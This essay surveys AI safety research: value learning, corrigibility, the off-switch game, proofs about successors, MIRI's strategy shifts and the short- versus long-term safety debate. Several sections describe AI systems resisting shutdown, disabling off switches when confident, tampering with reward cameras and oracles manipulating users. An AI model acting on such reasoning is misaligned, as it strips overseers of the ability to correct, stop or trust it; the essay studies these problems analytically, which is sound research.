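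Even a concrete goal is hard to specify. Soares and Fallenstein imagine rating a system by how much diamond exists in the world after it acts, defining diamond by its atomic structure. If the system models the world in terms of quantum physics, someone has to work out which patterns in that model count as the atoms in the definition. They call this problem ontology identification. Rewarding the system for what it observes instead would recreate the problem of the cleaning robot that closes its eyes to the mess.

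Training a system to behave well also doesn't determine which goal it ends up with. Soares observes that natural selection optimised human brains only for genetic fitness, yet people value love, beauty and good food for their own sake and use birth control. A trained AI system could similarly acquire a goal that matches its designers' goal during training but diverges from it once the system has more options.

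### Inferring values from behaviour

Many researchers have therefore looked for ways to have a system learn values. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it, so the designer supplies no reward. Russell wrote an early paper on the method in 2000 with Andrew Ng, who later made the Mars comparison.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. If a way of acting earns the highest possible total of some reward R, it also earns the highest possible total of R multiplied by any positive number. If the reward is zero whatever happens, every way of acting ties for best, so a reward of zero fits any behaviour.

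Researchers can exclude the zero reward by convention, but other ambiguities matter more. Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain. She may want to stay dry, or she may want to avoid an argument with a husband who worries about her. Both explanations fit her past behavior. They predict different behavior only when something changes, such as the husband going away for a week, and a powerful AI system would change many things.

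Human error adds to the problem. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. An observer can't tell which without assuming something about the player's skill, and a system that learns human values must likewise make assumptions about how people make mistakes. Some researchers hope to get these assumptions from models of cognition or neuropsychology. Developers of language models face a related ambiguity when they train on people's judgements of a model's answers.

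Russell's proposal is to make the machine aware that it doesn't know. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he sets out three principles for designing such machines:

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

A cleaning robot built this way would not know whether its owner minds losing a vase, so it would have a reason to ask before knocking one over. The principles leave hard questions open, such as how to weigh one person's preferences against another's and what to do about cruel preferences.

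### Resources, survival and the suspend button

Uncertainty matters so much to Russell because a machine without it would probably resist being switched off. He points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so self-preservation is a likely subgoal. This example is a good answer to people who argue that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone programmed it to, provided that the machine chooses its actions by predicting how well they serve a goal. It has less force for a machine that doesn't plan like that.

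The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources such as information, freedom of action and safety from disruption, which are useful for many tasks. Russell and colleagues suggest studying when acquiring them is the best strategy, including in simple systems that already show this behaviour. They also suggest work on goals of limited scope and on systems that heavily discount the future.

A designer might try to overcome self-preservation by including the off switch in the goal. Suppose the broom scores 10 for filling the cauldron if nobody presses a suspend button, and 0 for suspending itself if Mickey presses it. The broom then gains by keeping him away from the button. If suspending itself scores 20 instead, the broom gains by getting him to press the button, perhaps by frightening him.

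Scoring both outcomes 10 removes both incentives, but Soares explains that the system then behaves as if nobody would ever press the button. It won't deliberately tamper with the button, but it will approve a software update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignore the button. Soares wants a system that operators can switch from one goal to the other, that has no incentive to control which goal is active, and that has an incentive to keep the switch working. In 2017 he knew of no method that achieved all three.

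### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) took another route to corrigibility. Russell co-wrote it, and its model is close to his three principles. The robot aims to maximise value for a human but is unsure what she values, and it treats her use of the off switch as evidence of her values.

The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

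Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows whether the action is good, she will allow it when it is and switch the robot off when it isn't. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Her knowledge adds 4 to the expected value, so the robot does best to leave its off switch alone.

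Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides rationally, deferring to the human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if the robot is highly confident that it is good.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human judges correctly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is now worth

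0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4

Deferring is worth more than the 2 from acting only when q exceeds 0.6. If the human does no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth 1, and the robot has an incentive to disable the switch.

The threshold is the robot's own confidence that the action is good. If that confidence is p, with p above one half, and the person is right with probability q, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p + 10q − 10, so deferring is better exactly when q is greater than p. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will override a person who is right 95% of the time.

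People would sometimes want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. But a robot that is 99% sure and wrong would make the same calculation.

A fixed q is a simplification. In the paper's own model of human error, people are more likely to get a decision wrong when little depends on it. If the robot's belief about the action's value U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

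Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on the action's value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

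Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Further uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot could take more actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain will be too inefficient to be worth having.

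*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) keeps the main result in a more realistic setting, where the human communicates her preferences and the robot estimates them with a machine learning model. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough. The practical advice is to avoid machine learning models that ignore uncertainty.

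The original game has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A robot that keeps learning may also become more certain, and its incentive to defer shrinks as it does. I think the larger gap is

 that the model assumes a robot whose goal is to serve the human. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a trained system has that goal.

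### Proofs about successors

A corrigible machine might also design a successor that is not corrigible. Ideally, it would build a successor only after proving the successor safe, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle. According to the theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

Suppose machine A reasons in a formal system T and wants to build machine B, which also reasons in T and takes only actions it can prove safe. A can't check all of B's proofs in advance, because B will face situations A has never encountered. So A needs a general guarantee that any action B proves safe really is safe.

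But A can already prove that some actions are unsafe. With the general guarantee, A could conclude that T never proves those actions safe. An inconsistent system proves everything, so A would have proved within T that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case the proof is worthless.

A could use this kind of argument for a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation would have to be weaker than the one before. MIRI studied the problem as part of "Vingean reflection", its name for reliable reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a paper on it among the six that support the agenda.

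Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome the obstacle, or whether other equally strong verification methods would run into it. The obstacle rules out one route to certainty, but engineers trust bridges without that kind of proof, and a machine could presumably rely on strong evidence about its successor too. Today's neural networks don't choose their outputs by proving theorems, so the result matters more for what people could guarantee about a future system than for how present ones work.

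### What became of the programme

MIRI made this theoretical work, which it called agent foundations, its focus in 2013. *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning systems, that would take about half of the researchers' time. From 2017 MIRI put its main effort into a new, more engineering-heavy line of research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

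In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and communications over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive than they anticipated. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* sets the goal of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. One contributor dissented in a note to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term.

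The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to *MIRI updates*, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that this type of work would produce significant results in time. They then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller in 2025, and MIRI's governance researchers helped draft an international agreement. MIRI still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research at the end of 2025.

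Money does not explain the change of course. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, similar to its spending in recent years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a further $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, and says reserves have roughly tripled.

This history supports the claim that the research may take longer than the time available, but it casts some doubt on the claim that the problems were ready for useful work. MIRI had chosen them partly because they seemed tractable, yet Bourgon reports that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was required. This makes Ng's complaint that he would not know where to begin look more reasonable. But MIRI did not adopt his priorities. It still puts superintelligence first and now hopes to stop people from building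 it.

Others have carried on with the theory. Scott Garrabrant and other members of the agent foundations team left to continue as independent researchers. Vanessa Kosoy's research group, CoRAL, has funding until about the end of 2027 from Open Philanthropy and the British government bodies AISI and ARIA, according to the *ALTER Israel 2026 Mid-Year Update*. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which he and other academics founded in 2016. Work on the off-switch game also continues, with plans to extend the 2025 signalling version to repeated interactions between the robot and the human.

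## The argument that both agendas share one aim

Some researchers have worked on both agendas. Russell co-wrote the short-term and long-term lists of 2015. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the problem lists of 2016 and 2021, had already argued in 2015 that some projects could reduce both near and distant risks. Defenders of the shared-aim argument think more of the field should work this way. In steps, their argument is:

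1. Short-term research tries to make it safe for people to interact with AI systems that exist or soon will.
2. Long-term research tries to make it safe for people to interact with AI systems much more capable than today's.
3. So both have the same aim and apply it to different systems.
4. Two kinds of research with the same aim are opposed only if one advances at the other's expense.
5. Short-term and long-term research don't advance at each other's expense, because much of the work serves both.
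6. So researchers need not take sides.

The first two steps describe most work in AI safety fairly well. The argument depends mostly on step 5, which defenders support in different ways.

### How its defenders argue

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Steinhardt asked whether AI deserves as much care as engineers give a bridge, and whether it deserves more. He thought it clearly deserved as much, and that machine learning did not yet meet that standard because its models were opaque, fragile, and hard to split into parts that engineers could check separately. As an example of fragility, he cited a program that identified names in text with 92% accuracy on one dataset but only 58% on another that looked similar.

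He also thought, more tentatively, that highly capable AI would need extra precautions. A bridge has to do only a few things, such as not falling down, and engineers know which properties to measure. But people will want a highly capable AI system to do many things, and its abilities may change too fast for trial and error. Values are also harder to correct than knowledge. A system with a false belief will make wrong predictions and can notice them, but it may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values.

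Steinhardt then listed five kinds of research that people could start right away: algorithms that learn values, learning from indirect evidence, formal specification and verification, transparency, and the study of particular risks such as AI-aided cyberattacks. He expected them to make advanced systems safer and, in many cases, to be useful in the short term too. His claim gives researchers reasons to choose projects that serve both purposes, but it doesn't imply that all the important projects do.

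The 2016 list of concrete problems is the usual example of such work. Olah announced it on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and described all five problems as long-term research questions, although they concern accidents in ordinary machine learning. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) interviewed Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum that August. Over the summer, she had watched speakers at White House symposia insist on discussing only short-term issues. Amodei told her that the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI, so the distinction was unnecessary.

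Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, also names interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and adversarial examples as problems relevant to both agendas. She wants more people to work on these problems in current systems while considering whether their methods will scale to more advanced ones. She calls people who care about current systems and people who care about future ones "natural allies" because both want AI to have a positive impact on the world.

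Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh make a different case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argue that policies, research directions and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that researchers on immediate problems could benefit from long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency work. This is a good reason for the two groups to read each other's papers, but it doesn't depend on a shared aim, because groups with different aims can still help each other.

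### Presentists and futurists

Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that readers didn't need to choose between long-term and short-term threats, because some actions address both. In a longer paper, *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, he tries to explain why the two groups, which he calls presentists and futurists, disagree. He looks at what motivates each group before proposing a reconciliation.

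In his account, presentists want to work on real systems and avoid speculation. Many are computer scientists who judge research by its intellectual merit, and they see long-term AI as untestable. Some also worry about their reputations, since the field has gone through several cycles of hype and disappointment. When presentists turn to social problems, they look at the ones caused by the systems they already study.

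One group of futurists wants to build a machine with general intelligence because they regard it as the grand project of their field. The other starts from the ethical view that future lives count as much as present ones and could be far more numerous, and becomes interested in AI because it might affect all those lives. For this second group, AI competes for attention with nuclear war and global warming. Baum finds it ironic that the belief that people count equally leads one person to oppose racial bias in sentencing software and another to set that bias aside in favour of the distant future.

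Baum proposes a different division, between "societalists", who want to develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want to develop it for its own sake. This has an advantage over the old labels, which put people who fear superintelligence in the same faction as people who simply want to build it. Baum thinks societalists from both of the old factions could cooperate on persuading more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, on technical research that applies to any AI system, and on policy.

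The first of these depends on a guess about how norms spread. Baum suggests that campaigners start with near-term issues, because AI researchers find them easier to care about. Some of the people they persuade may go on to think about future generations. If the norm lasts, it will still be in place when long-term AI has become near-term AI. Baum compares it to the norms against slavery and racism, which have proved durable. But futurists would have to do most of the waiting under this plan, and those who expect superintelligence within ten years may reasonably doubt that there is time.

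### The two lists of 2015

Comparing the two lists that Russell and colleagues drew up is a more direct test of the claim that much of the work serves both agendas. The computer science section of the short-term list has the same four headings as the long-term list, but the topics under them differ.

| Heading | What it asks | Short-term topics | Long-term topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proofs about systems that learn, in surroundings the designer only partly knows | Proofs about systems that modify or improve themselves |
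| Validity | Are those the right requirements? | Requirements that omit something people want; rules for a self-driving car in an emergency | Learning human values; predicting how learned concepts apply in radically new situations |
| Security | Can someone manipulate the system? | Intruders, malware and exploitable bugs | Containing a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control | Can people still intervene? | Handing a vehicle back to its driver | Systems that don't resist shutdown or repurposing |

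Some short-term research applies almost unchanged to long-term safety. Russell and colleagues mention seL4, an operating system core that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Such software removes whole classes of bugs from whatever runs on top of it, whether a car's navigation or a far more capable system. Other topics belong to only one agenda. A lane-keeping system doesn't need to be contained, and a protocol for waking a drowsy driver won't do much for a machine that has a reason to keep people away from the controls.

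Verification and validity are easiest to compare using the document's form of safety proof, which shows that a system's behaviour will meet requirements ψ if assumptions φ about its environment hold. Suppose an engineer proves that a heating system will keep the thermometer at 20 degrees (ψ) if the boiler works and the thermometer is in the living room (φ).

The family can still be cold even if the proof is correct, either because the boiler breaks down (φ is false) or because they wanted a warm bedroom and nobody wrote that down (ψ is wrong). Russell and colleagues also describe a mixture of the two. If someone moves the thermometer into a sunny hallway, the system keeps its reading at 20 degrees while the living room gets cold. The system satisfies ψ, which would have been adequate if φ had held.

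Engineers can reduce their dependence on φ by proving less. They might prove that a car brakes whenever its sensors report an obstacle, which requires no model of the road, instead of proving that it brakes whenever there is an obstacle. Systems that learn are harder. Learning theory does offer guarantees, but they usually need far too much data. Suppose a program can choose among H possible rules and finds one that fits all of its m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new examples is below ε if

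m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A program with a million on-off settings has 2^1,000,000 possible rules, so ln H is about 693,000. Guaranteeing an error rate below 0.1% with 99% confidence takes about 693 million examples. The guarantee holds only if new examples come from the same source as the old ones. This is an assumption of the φ kind, and it fails when conditions change, for example when it snows.

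No amount of data or proof will establish that ψ is right. To prove that satisfying ψ leads to good results, an engineer would need a formal definition of "good", and would then face the same question about whether that definition is right. Steinhardt gives the example of a program that transcribes speech almost perfectly, where it is unclear what formal language could describe what the program does well. Russell and colleagues say that even for ordinary software, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

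### One fault in both lists

The short-term list includes a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again. The remedy is to make its goal a clean floor instead of collecting dirt.

But something has to measure how clean the floor is. Suppose a ceiling camera does this, and the robot gets one point for each minute the camera shows a clean floor. People keep dropping crumbs, so a robot that cleans as well as it can earns only 50 points an hour. A robot that covers the camera with a picture of a clean floor earns 60. An ordinary vacuum cleaner can't reach the ceiling, so it can only earn points by cleaning. A more capable machine might climb up to the camera, break into its software or persuade the owner's child to hold up the picture.

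This version of the fault is on the long-term list, where Russell and colleagues expect that agents will try to manipulate or directly control their reward signals once they become very capable and general. The designer of the vacuum cleaner could have tested the new reward for years without finding anything wrong with it, since the floor stayed clean and the camera was out of reach. The same reward fails once the machine is capable enough to tamper with the camera.

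This supports the argument that the agendas share a problem more than it supports the argument that they share a remedy. The vacuum cleaner and the more capable machine both exploit a gap between what people measure and what they want, so a researcher who studies that gap in a household robot is studying a real part of the long-term problem. But rewriting the reward, which works for the vacuum cleaner, is a poor remedy for a machine that can find a new loophole each time. One proposal on the long-term list is to have the system learn what people prefer by observing them, so that it doesn't depend on a fixed score.

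### Grounding superintelligence in existing science

Sarma and colleagues go further than most defenders of the argument. They see an "organic continuum" between contemporary safety problems and those of superintelligence, and argue that plenty of existing research is relevant to the latter. They hoped this would reassure scientists who doubted that long-term safety was a serious subject. Their proposals are specific enough to show how many of the problems of superintelligence existing science can address.

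Their example from medicine is a diagnostic system that recommends unusual treatments and can't explain them. Suppose it prescribes a combination of drugs that no doctor would have chosen, and the patient reacts in a way the system didn't predict. The doctor on duty has never seen the combination and doesn't know what it was for, but she has to decide what to do. If she had been able to understand the system's reasoning, she could have questioned the plan beforehand.

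This is a good small-scale model of one worry about superintelligence, which is that a machine could lead people into situations where their experience no longer helps them. It doesn't cover another worry, that the machine might have a reason to give a false explanation.

The second proposal concerns systems that infer someone's values from her behaviour, which have to start with some idea of what people are like. Sarma and colleagues think neuroscience and psychology could supply that idea, and suggest dividing human values roughly into what people share with other mammals, what human cognition adds, and what comes from several thousand years of culture. A better starting point would let the system learn from fewer examples, which matters if it is acting on the world while it learns.

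The probabilities a system starts with could affect how many observations it needs to learn a person's values. Suppose each choice it observes is twice as likely under the correct account of those values as under a rival account. If the system starts by giving the two accounts equal probability, seven observations raise the probability of the correct one above 99%. If it starts by giving the correct account a probability of one in a thousand, it needs 17 observations to pass 99%. If it starts by giving the correct account zero probability, no number of observations will raise that probability.

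A false finding from psychology could be worse than no finding, and other laboratories have been unable to reproduce many of the field's published findings. Sarma and colleagues therefore propose a programme to replicate "linchpin" results, which support a large body of other work. Researchers would nominate studies on a wiki and debate which to repeat.

One dispute they mention affects their proposal. Some neuroscientists hold that emotions come from evolved programs in the brain. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that people mostly construct them through social inference, and that the evidence from animal and brain studies may be unreliable. If she is right, "mammalian values" may be a poor starting point. A strength of the proposal is that replication would be worth doing even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. However, replication may not settle this dispute, because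 researchers can agree on experimental results and still disagree about how to interpret them.

### Theorem provers as small oracles

The third proposal starts from the idea of making superintelligence safer by building it as an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Some researchers hoped that an oracle would make solving value alignment less urgent, because it could affect the world only through its user. But a very capable oracle might talk its user into giving it more power. Proposed precautions include allowing it only yes-or-no answers and resetting it after each question, so that it can't pursue a long plan.

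Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, looked for an existing system that resembles an oracle closely enough to study. They rejected consumer products such as IBM's Watson and the answer boxes in search engines because the designs varied widely and seemed unlikely to last. They chose computer algebra systems, which scientists use to solve equations and work out integrals.

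These programs are fast and occasionally wrong. When asked to solve (x − 1)² / (x − 1) = 0, one may simplify the left side to x − 1 and give the answer x = 1. But putting 1 into the original expression gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the equation has no solution. Similarly, a program will give xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) as the integral of xⁿ, but this divides by zero when n is −1. The correct answer in that case is the logarithm of x.

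A theorem prover makes fewer mistakes of this kind because it accepts only steps that follow strictly from its axioms, but it is laborious to use and often bad at simplifying expressions. Sarma and Hay describe a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which needed both kinds of program. The theorem prover Isabelle set up a proof by induction, which required showing that the claim is true for 5 and that if it is true for some number x, it is also true for x + 1. The second part required expanding (x + 1)⁵, which the algebra program Maple did.

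The combination of theorem prover and algebra program is only as trustworthy as the algebra program. Developers can rebuild the algebra inside the theorem prover, so that it checks every step, but that would mean redoing hundreds of person-years of programming. Sarma and Hay also suggest measures that take less work, such as flagging each step that relied on the algebra program and rating how reliable that type of step usually is. They argue that a superintelligent system with a faulty mathematical component could cause an accident or exploit the fault to give its user answers that are hard to check.

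A student could start this work now, and mathematicians would benefit from it whether or not superintelligence arrives. But a theorem prover only checks that a conclusion follows from its premises. The user still has to state the right theorem, which is the problem of ψ again, and even a flawless proof doesn't stop an oracle from manipulating the person who reads it. General-purpose language models are also now much closer to oracles than any algebra program is, so the example looks less natural than it did in 2017.

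Sarma and Hay present their approach as a moderate one for a young field, and they concede that superintelligence will raise entirely new issues "that have no context in contemporary research". This is hard to reconcile with a smooth continuum between short-term and long-term research, because if some long-term problems have no counterpart in current research, a researcher can't reach all of them by extending current work.

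### Motive, problems and methods

"The two agendas share one aim" can mean that the researchers have the same motive, that they study the same problems, or that they use the same methods. The evidence for these claims differs, and so do their implications.

The claim about motives is the easiest to accept, as long as it stays general. Nearly everyone in the field wants AI not to hurt people. Krakovna herself says that more specific motives tend to differ, since people who care mainly about social justice are more likely to work on algorithmic bias, and those who care mainly about the long-term future are more likely to work on superintelligence. She argues that the two fields therefore hardly compete, because they attract different people and donors. This is plausible, but it relies on the groups wanting different things. The more closely their motives match, the more likely they are to apply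 for the same jobs and grants.

Nor does a common motive tell anyone how to divide a budget. Suppose a foundation can pay ten researchers and wants to prevent as much harm as possible. The first few people on each agenda do the most good and later ones add less, so let s short-term researchers prevent a√s units of harm and l long-term researchers prevent b√l. The foundation does best when

l / s = b² / a²

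If a and b are equal, it should hire five of each. If b is three times a, it should hire one short-term researcher and nine long-term ones. Two directors who agree completely about the aim can still disagree about b, and so split the ten posts differently, because one expects superintelligence in ten years and the other doesn't expect it this century.

A shared aim does make the disagreement clearer. Because both directors want to prevent harm, they can argue about how much harm each project would prevent. If one of them wanted to advance mathematics instead, they would have no common measure for comparing projects.

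The claim about problems matters more, because the budget problem shrinks if one researcher can serve both purposes. The 2015 lists partly support that claim. Both include wrong specifications and software bugs, but only the long-term list includes self-modifying systems and containment. Russell and colleagues also advise researchers working on machine learning guarantees to focus on the kinds of unexpected generalisation that would cause the most trouble in very capable systems. That advice would be unnecessary if any work on generalisation served both purposes equally well. Krakovna's request that people keep scalability in mind also implies that work on present systems can serve the long term, but that researchers have to choose it with that in mind.

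The claim about methods is the strongest and the least certain. Only experiments can show whether a method that finds hidden behaviour in a small network will also find it in a system that can recognise the test. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, identify this uncertainty as one reason the communities diverge. Some researchers treat the failures of present systems as small-scale demonstrations of the difficulties that value alignment will bring, while others think extrapolating from them to future systems is unwarranted. Someone who rejects the extrapolation can accept all of the shared-aim argument's claims about motives and still see no reason for a superintelligence theorist to study image classifiers.

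### Agreeing without sharing reasons

Stix and Maas try to base cooperation on a weaker assumption. They borrow the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law, where it means an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. It suits cases where the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a practical decision can't wait. They say such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

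Stix and Maas take their examples from policy. People focused on the short term may want researchers to think harder before publishing a powerful model because criminals could use it next month, while those focused on the long term may want this because openness could be disastrous once systems are far more capable. Both groups can support the same publication rules. Their other examples are military AI, disinformation, and tools that let governments or companies shape what people believe. The first group worries that such tools are a surveillance problem now, and the second that a future generation could use them to make its own values permanent.

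Stix and Maas think division between short-term and long-term researchers could do serious harm. In 2003 a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned into a caricature of their whole field, which Stix and Maas regard as a missed opportunity to influence policy. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. Three or four historical cases can't show how often unity succeeds, and the missile scientists may have been united because their goal was unusually clear. Still, the cases are consistent with the advice to agree on something specific.

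Stix and Maas describe several weaknesses in their own proposal, including that an agreement can be brittle when it leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose both groups support a law that makes chatbots identify themselves as machines, one to protect consumers from fraud and the other to help regulators keep track of persuasive systems. A company then offers to replace the visible notice with a hidden signal that only regulators can read. This may satisfy the second group, but the first loses what it wanted, and the original agreement gives them no basis for deciding which group is right.

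An early agreement can also end a useful argument. Two groups that settle on one policy might both have come to prefer another if they had kept talking. And the proposal assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying debate is stuck, though Stix and Maas acknowledge that others may dispute this.

It also works better for laws than for research budgets. A publication rule can satisfy both groups at once, but a post given to a corrigibility theorist can't also go to a robustness engineer. The groups could still bargain over posts or fund projects that both consider useful, but they would again have to work out which projects those are.

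The last danger is that people will agree on wording without agreeing on a policy. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because a vague principle such as "responsible AI development" hides the disagreement and achieves nothing. The shared aim is open to the same objection. Thousands of people with incompatible views signed the 2015 letter, which said that AI systems must do what people want but committed none of them to any particular experiment. Stix and Maas recommend tying each agreement to something people can check, such as a certification scheme that names the safety tests a product has to pass.

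## The argument that short-term and long-term are the wrong categories

Prunkl and Whittlestone think the problem is the division into short-term and long-term research itself. Defenders of the shared-aim argument accept that division and try to reconcile the two kinds of research. Prunkl and Whittlestone collected definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" and found that writers used the words for several things at once. In a 2017 career guide, for instance, Miles Brundage called issues near-term if society was already grappling with them, and long-term if they would arise only, or much more, with far more advanced AI. AI-aided cyberattacks meet both definitions, because they exist now and will probably get much worse as AI improves.

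Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- **Capability:** how advanced are the AI systems under study?
- **Time of impact:** how far in the future are the effects on society?
- **Certainty:** how well established and well understood is the issue?
- **Extremity:** how large is the harm that the research is meant to prevent?

The word "term" can refer to either capability or time of impact. Certainty and extremity are not directly related to time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as motives for choosing a topic. All four dimensions are matters of degree. Even if each had only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and the usual labels describe two of them.

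People still treat the dimensions as one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that when the AI executive Aidan Gomez criticised the focus of the AI Safety Summit, he used "existential threats" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a study of the AI safety community that describes its members as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". That description doesn't obviously include a researcher who worries about a catastrophe next year.

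### A survey that answered a different question

Prunkl and Whittlestone's example of a misdirected dispute began in 2016, when Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity. His evidence, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, was a single question that AAAI sent to 193 of its fellows on his behalf in March 2016. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and he could therefore place 92.5% of the answers in that category.

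The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom had expressly denied that his argument depended on a breakthrough being close. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. That survey hadn't asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous, whereas Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm. More than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's figures would equally support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

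Bostrom's argument doesn't require superintelligence to be imminent, but someone can accept this and still think that the work should wait. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the danger from superintelligence now.

The two sides' other writing supports this reading. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) calls for research because its two authors think making human-level AI safe will take several decades. They call for it even though they expect human-level AI later than most AI scientists do. Etzioni later proposed waiting for warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists fully self-driving cars and AI doctors among these signs.

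Suppose the warning signs appear W years before dangerous systems do, and the safety research takes R years. Waiting for the signs is safe only if W is at least R. If the signs appear ten years ahead and the research takes thirty, the research will finish twenty years late, whether superintelligence arrives in 2060 or 2160. A survey of arrival dates measures neither W nor R. It also doesn't show whether research done before the signs appear would be useful, which Ng doubted. *Why They Disagree* (2025) finds a similar pattern in later debates about AI risk, where people differ over standards of evidence, over priorities, and over whether precaution is premature or overdue.

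### Four projects

Prunkl and Whittlestone plotted research groups by capability and time of impact. They put the AI Now Institute in the corner for present systems and immediate effects, and their own work in the area for present or fairly near-future systems and medium- to long-term effects. Individual projects can be placed on all four dimensions, although some of the placements below are debatable.

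| Project | Systems studied | Time of impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a program that looks for tumours in X-rays | Present | Immediate | High | Grave for a patient, limited overall |
| Studying the lasting effects of biased decision systems | Present | Decades | High for the bias, lower for its later effects | Moderate to large |
| Finding reward hacking in a current language model | Present | Immediate, perhaps with worse to come | High for the fault, low for what it implies about later models | Small now, possibly extreme later |
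| Proving theorems about self-modifying agents | Far beyond present ones | Unknown | High for the theorem, low for its relevance | Possibly extreme |

The X-ray project is short-term in every sense. The theorems fit "long-term" fairly well, except that nobody knows when self-modifying agents will arrive. If they arrived in five years, the theorems would still be about systems far more capable than today's, and the work would be urgent.

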